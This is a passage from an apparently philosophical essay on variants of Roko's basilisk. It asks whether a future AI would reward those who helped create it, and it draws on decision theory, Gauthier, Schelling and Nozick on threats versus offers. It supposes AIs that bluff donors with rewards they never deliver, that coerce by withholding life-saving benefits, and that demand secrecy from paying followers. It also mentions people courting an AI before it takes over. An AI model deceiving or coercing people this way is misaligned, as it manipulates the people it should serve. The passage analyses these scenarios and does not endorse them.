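Both the AI and the donor prefer the top row to the bottom one. But once the AI exists, it already has the benefit of her gift, and paying her would reduce its payoff from 1,000 to 999. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) therefore pays nothing. She can predict this, so she refuses to give, and the AI gets 0. She would give only if she thought she had more than a 20% chance of getting the reward.

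The AI can't change the past by rewarding people any more than it can by punishing them. Anyone who argues both that the AI would therefore have no reason to punish anyone and that it would do better to offer rewards has to explain why promises are different from threats.

An AI that chooses between whole policies could have a reason to reward donors, because it might expect them to foresee whether it will. It would also have a reason to bluff. If hopeful people would donate whether or not the AI was going to reward them, it does best to take the benefit and reward nobody.

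However, a policy of paying donors has to influence far fewer people to be worthwhile than a policy of punishing refusers does. Suppose that a million people know about the AI, and that 1,000 of them would each give 1,000 even if it would ignore everyone. An AI that ignores everyone gets 1,000,000. An AI that pays each donor 1 gets 999 per gift, so it needs only two more donors to do better than ignoring everyone. An AI that punishes everyone who refuses, at a cost of 1 each, needs 999 more donors, because it has almost a million people to punish.

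The objection that ordinary people can't tell what a future AI will do is therefore weaker against a promise than against a threat. It still has some force, because people's hopes may have no connection with the AI's real policy, in which case that policy probably wouldn't bring in even two extra donors.

### Promises that have already worked

Schelling observed that a promise takes resources to carry out when it works, while a threat takes resources to carry out when it fails. An AI that has to reward a donor has therefore already got what it wanted from her, while an AI that has to punish someone for not donating has got nothing from her.

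This difference matters for Gauthier's later test, which a commitment passes if carrying it out leaves you better off than never having made it. Punishing the donor for refusing fails the test, but paying her for giving passes, because the AI ends up with 999 instead of 0. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier also holds that it is irrational to form an intention that it would be irrational to act on. An AI that reasoned this way could make sincere promises but could not normally make sincere threats.

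Gauthier thinks you should keep even promises that were more generous than they had to be. Suppose you offer someone $100 for an object they would have sold for $50. If it is worth $100 to you, you should pay the full price, because nobody would deal with a person who felt free to back out of any offer that later seemed excessive. By the same reasoning, an AI that had promised the donor 50 should give her 50, even if 11 would have been enough to persuade her.

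More strangely, the test seems to count against rewarding people who would have helped anyway. The AI would have had their gifts without promising them anything, so rewarding them leaves it slightly worse off than if it had made no promise. An AI choosing between policies would also prefer not to reward them, if it could tell who they were. The most altruistic donors would then get nothing, and the rewards would go to people who had helped in order to get them.

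As with threats, Gauthier's test can't by itself give an AI a reason to keep a promise it never made. But the test does mean that someone can think an AI should keep the promises it would have made without also having to think it should carry out the threats it would have made.

The donor has her own reasons to treat threats and offers differently. If the AI can predict her accurately, refusing threats raises her payoff from −10 to 0, while refusing this offer would lower it from 40 to 0. This is why someone can follow Yudkowsky's advice to ignore blackmail and still accept beneficial trades.

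But a policy of ignoring threats can go badly wrong. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) gives an example. You and Parfit are on a desert island, and each of you can see fairly well what the other is disposed to do. You try to make him your slave by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. His only way to stay free is to become someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow you both up unless he gives you a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a disposition it was rational to acquire, he should refuse, even though he knows you will then set off the bomb and kill you both.

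Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, but by his 1994 test, Parfit should presumably hand over the coconut, since dying is worse than the slavery he was trying to avoid. Accepting good offers has no comparable danger, because a donor who trusts an AI that doesn't pay loses only 10. So even people who doubt that we should always refuse threats can agree that we should accept a good offer that is likely to be honoured.

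### Builders and gratitude

The AI's builders could give it a reason to reward people who helped. They exist while people are still deciding whether to help, so they can promise the rewards themselves and design the AI to keep that promise. They could also design it to punish those who didn't help, but they have a selfish reason to prefer rewards, because they would receive them as helpers. The last person able to change the design has good reason to remove a disposition to punish, but she would lose her own reward by removing a disposition to reward.

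Other people might also distrust the arrangement, because builders who can write rewards into an AI can write very large ones for themselves, and almost everyone else would have reason to object. Companies already pay people to build AI, in salaries and shares that courts will enforce, so a doubtful promise from the AI would add little. The promise might matter more to Roko's donors, since his original complaint was that people who give to efficient charities get no comparable reward.

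A benevolent AI might benefit the donor without having promised anything, because it wants people to be happy. If it gives her interests more than a fiftieth of the weight she gives them herself, a benefit worth 50 to her is worth more to the AI than the 1 it gives up to provide it, so even a CDT agent would provide it. But this AI would have just as much reason to benefit someone who had refused to help, so nobody would need to help in order to get the benefit.

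People would still have a reason to want such an AI to exist, but one person's gift makes very little difference to whether it does. If a gift raised the AI's chance of existing by one in a million, a selfish donor would give up 10 only if the life the AI would give her were worth more than 10 million to her. The benefit from a generally benevolent AI is therefore credible, but it gives people little incentive to donate.

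A grateful AI would not have this problem. Like a vengeful AI, it would follow through because it wanted to, but designers are much more likely to want a grateful AI. It would also reward different people than a purely strategic AI would. We tend to feel most grateful to people who would have helped us regardless of any reward, and the strategic AI would leave them out.

It is less clear that an AI would owe anyone thanks for creating it, especially if they did it for humanity's benefit and not the AI's. A better case for rewards might be that other people would want to thank them. If donors had helped prevent human extinction, everyone who survived would owe them something, and an AI acting on humanity's considered wishes might reward them on everyone's behalf.

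### Norms among distant agents

A future AI might also take into account agents it will never meet. The universe may contain many civilisations and AIs that can't communicate but can reason about one another. Some people who study cooperation between such agents think each agent should work out which norms nearly all agents would accept, instead of bargaining with one imagined partner at a time. An agent could do this by reasoning, without simulating anyone, and the process would look a lot like ordinary moral philosophy.

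One plausible norm is respect for boundaries, which roughly means not interfering with someone's body, home or territory without their consent. Agents with very different goals could all benefit from it. Torturing a donor would violate this norm, but giving her a reward she could decline would not.

But an AI could understand a norm and still ignore it. The more powerful it is, the less it needs anyone else's cooperation, though it can't be sure that nothing more powerful exists elsewhere. Distant civilisations also can't see how it treats its donors, so breaking the norm wouldn't damage its reputation with them. It would have a reason to comply only if it treated its own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose, or as settling what they choose, and an agent following causal decision theory would do neither.

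The norms might also be harsher than this suggests. Players in the economic experiments often punished those who didn't contribute to a common project. Distant agents might agree to do the same, and count refusing to help create a friendly AI as a failure to contribute.

These agents seem less likely to agree on torture, because almost any agent could end up as the target, and none would want others to spend time working out what it would hate most. This is a reason to expect norms against the basilisk's punishment in particular, but it gives little reason to expect rewards, since an AI could obey a rule against torture by leaving everyone alone.

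### When withholding a benefit is a threat

A superintelligence might be able to cure every disease and give everyone a wonderful life using very little of its resources. If it did this only for the people who had helped create it, everyone else would grow old and die, as people always have. One could describe this as rewarding the helpers or as punishing everyone else with death.

The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed cases like this in his essay "Coercion" (1969), where he argued that whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on how its consequences compare with the normal or expected course of events. Suppose you are drowning, and a man in a boat will take you ashore only if you promise him a large sum. His proposal is an offer to save you if we would expect you to drown without him, but a threat to let you drown if we would expect anyone in a boat to rescue a drowning person.

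What we expect can mean what usually happens or what morality requires. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every morning, and one day says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. When the two comparisons give different answers, Nozick proposes using whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the owner is making a threat.

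By this standard, the AI's proposal is probably a threat too. If it could save everyone with almost no effort, most people would say it ought to, and the people it left to die would certainly prefer that. Someone who thinks an AI owes nothing to people who didn't help it would disagree. In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer accepts that such disagreements are partly moral, because he thinks a threat must leave you worse off than you have a right to be.

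David Zimmerman, in "Coercive Wage Offers" (1981), tried to define coercive offers without a moral baseline. For him, an offer is coercive if the person making it also actively keeps you out of a situation you would much prefer. An AI that merely withheld its medicine would not be coercing anyone by this definition, but a singleton that also stopped people from building a more generous AI might be.

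Gauthier suggests a test that also avoids moral questions: a statement is a threat if you would be acting against your own interests by carrying it out. If you tell your neighbour that you won't help with their harvest unless they help with yours, you aren't threatening them, because you lose nothing by keeping your labour to yourself. But if your neighbour stops helping to maintain a lane you both use, and you say that you will let it fall apart unless they start again, you are threatening them, because you need the lane yourself.

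Whether the AI is making a threat or an offer depends on what it wants. An indifferent AI is making an offer, because it saves resources by giving nothing to people who didn't help. But letting those people die would go against a benevolent AI's values, so a benevolent AI is making a threat.

The donor can use this test to work out what would happen if the AI knew she would never help. Say the wonderful life is worth 50 to her and she still loses 10 by helping. A benevolent AI that knew she would never help would gain nothing by excluding her, so she gets 50 by refusing and 40 by helping. An indifferent AI would give her nothing if she refused, so she gets 0 by refusing and 40 by helping. She should therefore refuse the benevolent AI's terms and accept the indifferent AI's, provided the indifferent AI will keep its promise. But it has little reason to reward her once it has what it wants.

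Roko's original AI threatens people on any of these accounts, because it makes some donors much worse off than if it had never existed. His ban on negative incentives is harder to apply to milder cases. If the ban only stops the AI from making donors worse off than they would have been without it, the AI could still let the less generous ones die of old age. A ban on treating any donor worse than anyone else would also stop the AI from rewarding some donors more than others. Builders could instead guarantee everyone a good life and add rewards on top, though people who expect a good life anyway may not give up much for a slightly better one.

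### Which helpers the AI would reward

People who work on AI safety have discussed how a benevolent AI should treat those who contributed before it existed. It could divide resources in proportion to the good each person had done, which would give people an incentive to do good now if they foresaw it. But someone who had done a lot of good might not use a large share of the resources well. The AI could instead distribute resources wherever they would do the most good from then on, but this would give nobody a selfish reason to help. Some mixture might work best, and a trustworthy superintelligence could presumably find a better answer than we can.

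Rewards could easily favour people who are already powerful. A rich donor can give more than a poor one, and the head of an AI company can affect the outcome more than either. The commenter who described Roko's Deceiver imagined an AI that offered larger rewards to people who could pay higher fees, and made them keep the arrangement secret so that others wouldn't resent it. If the AI rewarded control over AI systems, it would encourage people to seize that control instead of making the systems safe. Roko measured gifts as a share of disposable income, which would at least treat a poor donor who gave everything as well as a rich donor who did the same.

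A more serious worry is that rewards would encourage people to gamble with everyone's lives. Suppose someone can take charge of an AI project and have a 10% chance of saving the world, with a 90% chance that everyone dies. If they stand aside, somebody else will have a 15% chance of saving it. Let an ordinary survivor's future be worth 1 and the future of whoever saves the world be worth $R$. A selfish person takes charge if

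$$0.1R > 0.15$$

So if saving the world gets them more than one and a half times what an ordinary survivor gets, they will take charge, even though this raises the chance that everyone dies by five percentage points. The AI can't deter them by punishing failure, because if they fail, there is no friendly AI and nobody left to punish.

The AI could avoid this by keeping $R$ below 1.5, but people would then have less reason to make large sacrifices. It could also judge people by what they should have expected at the time instead of by how things turned out, so someone who took a reckless gamble and got lucky would receive no credit. But to discourage such gambles properly, the AI might have to give these people less than it gave those who had done nothing, which starts to look like punishment again.

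One suggested compromise starts everyone with an equal share and reduces the shares of people who took reckless risks, but never below zero, so that the AI never sets out to hurt anyone. For example, someone whose gamble had a two-thirds chance of killing everyone might keep a third of a share. In the earlier case, the person who took charge would keep a tenth of a share and have only a 10% chance of living to receive it. Their expected share would be 0.01, compared with 0.15 for standing aside. This removes the selfish reason to gamble, but gives people no selfish reason to do anything difficult or expensive to help.

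Rewards may also attract people who mainly want to be on the winning side. *Instrumental convergence and the case for being a helper* proposes a "Roko's Basilisk Society" whose members would publicly support AI to gain its favour before it takes over, and would discuss how to show convincingly that they supported its likely goals. The proposal is one person's idea and partly a thought experiment, so it is little evidence of how many people would join. The plan does not depend on the AI being good for humanity. Wanting a reward from whichever AI takes over gives people no reason to care whether it is safe, and may give them a reason to hurry it along.

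An AI trying to reduce existential risk would have to deny such people rewards, and perhaps reward some of those who had slowed AI development. Donors would then need to know which kinds of help it would value, as well as whether it would deliver the rewards.

Rival AIs could make promises too. Suppose each of the ten equally likely AIs in the earlier example would give 50 to its own helpers and nothing to anyone else. Helping one of them would then be worth 5 on average but cost 10, so a selfish donor should help none of them, and she would have nothing to fear from them. She might do better by supporting research that would make any of them safer, since more than one of the possible AIs could have a reason to reward her for it.
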